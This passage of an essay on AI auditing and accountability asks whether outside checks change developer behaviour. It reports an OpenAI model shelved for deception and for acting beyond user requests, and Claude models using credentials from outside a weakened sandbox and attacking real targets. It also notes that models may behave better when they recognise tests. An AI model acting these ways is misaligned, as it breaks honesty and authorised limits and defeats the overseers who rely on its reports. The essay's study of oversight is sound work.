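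The comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% that year, Amazon would have improved by about 19 percentage points without being named, slightly more than IBM did. Five companies are also too few to rule out chance, and face analysis was improving quickly anyway. The largest gains were for darker-skinned women, which is consistent with the companies responding to the audit, but general progress would have produced the same pattern because the programs already made almost no mistakes about lighter-skinned men.

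The audit probably sped up the improvements, given the timing and the companies' own statements, although the figures don't show by how much. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies their results before publication, and both IBM and Microsoft replied publicly.

The second test reused the photographs from the first, so the companies might have tuned their programs to those pictures. *Saving Face* (2020) makes that less likely, because it used different photographs, of celebrities, and again found smaller disparities at companies that had been audited before. But it also found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in guessing a person's sex, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited them, so outside audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditors measured. An AI developer could similarly block the virus prompts in a published report and leave related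 ones unblocked.

The larger changes came later and had more than one cause. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon paused police use of its system for a year. Campaigners had cited the audits, but the companies had known the results for more than a year.

The link is clearer in the case of Twitter, which used an algorithm to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. In 2020, users posted examples in which it seemed to favour white faces. Twitter's own researchers tested it and found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, Twitter publicly acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews. Anyone with an account could see that change, but users of a chatbot have no comparable way to see whether its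 developer has made it less deceptive.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately.

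OpenAI's stated reason for holding back the model was therefore its own tests. Outside pressure may still have made the company more willing to act on them. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes industry leaders warning at the time about the risks of more powerful AI. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same results would have stopped a release a year earlier. The press did affect what the public learned, because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

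Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests on a model it has not released. But giving up a planned launch is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is better evidence that it took the results seriously than a statement saying so.

The episode also shows that improvements may not last. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said its tests showed GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had attacked outside targets in the British government's test. If GPT-6 Astra improved because of that test, the next version lost some of the improvement within weeks.

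By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). In Gray Swan's tests it cheated less than any other model. This outside evidence is welcome, but it doesn't come from the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. To show that it had corrected the fault, OpenAI would need to publish both models' results on those two tests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, similarly call on companies to test a model both before and after adding safety measures. With only the later result, a reader can't tell whether the measures worked or the model was never dangerous in the way tested.

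Sometimes a developer revises its claim without changing the model. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, according to the card's change log. The addition warns that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It is unclear from the log whether a critic prompted the change. Such a revision is far easier for a company than cancelling a launch, but it makes the claim more accurate.

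### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic has reported a much larger improvement. In one of its tests, a model works in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic had reason to work on this behaviour from both its own tests and the British one, since Mythos 5 had attacked real targets in each. The unsanctioned actions in the British test are hard to dismiss as a fluke, because the technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison reports 19 in 122 attempts. But the timing alone doesn't show which of these events influenced Anthropic, or whether it had already begun the work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, so the cause of the fall was not unique to Mythos 5.2.

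The company that trained the models also designed the test, ran it and reported the result. AISI's October study of its own incident provides some outside support, since newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario. But those models also said more often that they were being tested, as did Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's tests, so some of the improvement could come from models recognising tests. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is so large that the models have probably changed in some real way, but the rate in ordinary work may not be 3.1%.

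### Audits that only reassure

If outside checks seldom change what developers do, they could still make developers look more trustworthy. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, criticised auditing in general on these grounds in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. He argued that auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted, sometimes in a separate department that had little effect on the real work. The public was reassured anyway, and when an audit failed to prevent a scandal, the usual response was to demand more audits.

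Illinois's planned audits fit this description in one respect, because the auditor will mainly check whether a company follows its own rules.

Later writers have called the misuse of such checks audit-washing. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that a poorly defined audit can give false assurance about a harmful system. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced in January 2021 that an independent audit had found no problem with bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution who read the audit, objected that it covered only one use of the software and none of the facial analysis that people had criticised. The auditor may have done that narrow job well, but the company's announcement implied more than the audit had found.

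The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Bak-Coleman makes this charge against existing evaluators, using an invented example in which a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would make such an evaluation look independent when it was not. The example shows gaps in the rules, but it does not show that any evaluator has behaved this way.

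Defenders of outside checks can answer that this criticism applies only to weak ones. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution after an experiment by the regulator made auditors report more truthfully, so an audit can change conduct when its results reach someone who can punish. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to embed several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. A company would find it harder to advertise a clean result if a second evaluator could publish a different one.

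This reply is convincing about what checks could do, but less convincing about most existing checks. For instance, METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but no regulator has to act on it. Few responses are documented, as Power's theory would predict. But the same would be true if developers fixed most faults quietly, so the Belfer Center figures cannot show whether audit-washing is common.

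### Duties to answer and to fix

In aviation, medicines and finance, someone has to answer a serious finding, and there is a way for others to learn what happened next. These are the American rules:

| Field | Duty after a finding | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Department of Transportation must answer a recommendation from accident investigators within 90 days, and give reasons if it refuses | The investigators publish the reply and whether they find it acceptable |
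| Medicines | A manufacturer that receives a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has 15 working days to reply | The FDA publishes the letter, and may publish a second one after it has checked the corrections |
| Finance | An audit firm has 12 months to correct weaknesses that inspectors find in its quality control | The inspectors' criticisms stay secret if the firm corrects them in time |

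The aviation rule would address silent fixes most directly. The accident investigators can't compel anyone to accept a recommendation, but any refusal and the reasons for it are public. If AI developers had to say within 90 days whether they had fixed a fault, planned to fix it or rejected the finding, outsiders could sort the 154 findings into those three groups, which call for very different reactions.

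U.S. audit rules give firms an incentive to fix the problems that inspectors find. A sample inspection report from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has a non-public appendix for observations about an audit firm's quality control. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the firm can keep these criticisms private by correcting the weaknesses within a year. An AI evaluator could make developers the same offer for flaws that would help attackers. The public would then never hear about the flaws that developers fixed in time, which would make it harder to learn from them.

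In medicines regulation, the FDA checks the repair itself before closing a case, rather than relying only on the manufacturer's word that it has dealt with the problem. For AI, the original evaluator could repeat the test, but should also use new questions of the same kind, because a developer could otherwise pass by correcting only the published examples. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may do this.

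Some proposals for AI already contain parts of this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending an evaluator's full findings, including confidential ones, to both the company and an oversight body, so that the body could hold the company to any corrective action. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends these over summaries partly because they help readers better judge whether a developer's promised action would deal with the problem.

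A duty to answer findings would not create much work, because the 179 significant findings appeared over three and a half years, or about four a month for the whole industry. Fixing the faults could take far more work, and a company should not have to change a model because of a mistaken test, so someone would have to settle disputes. Developers might also respond by giving fewer evaluators access to their models. Most of those who examine AI models before release still need the developer's permission, whereas airlines and drug manufacturers cannot avoid a finding by refusing an inspection.
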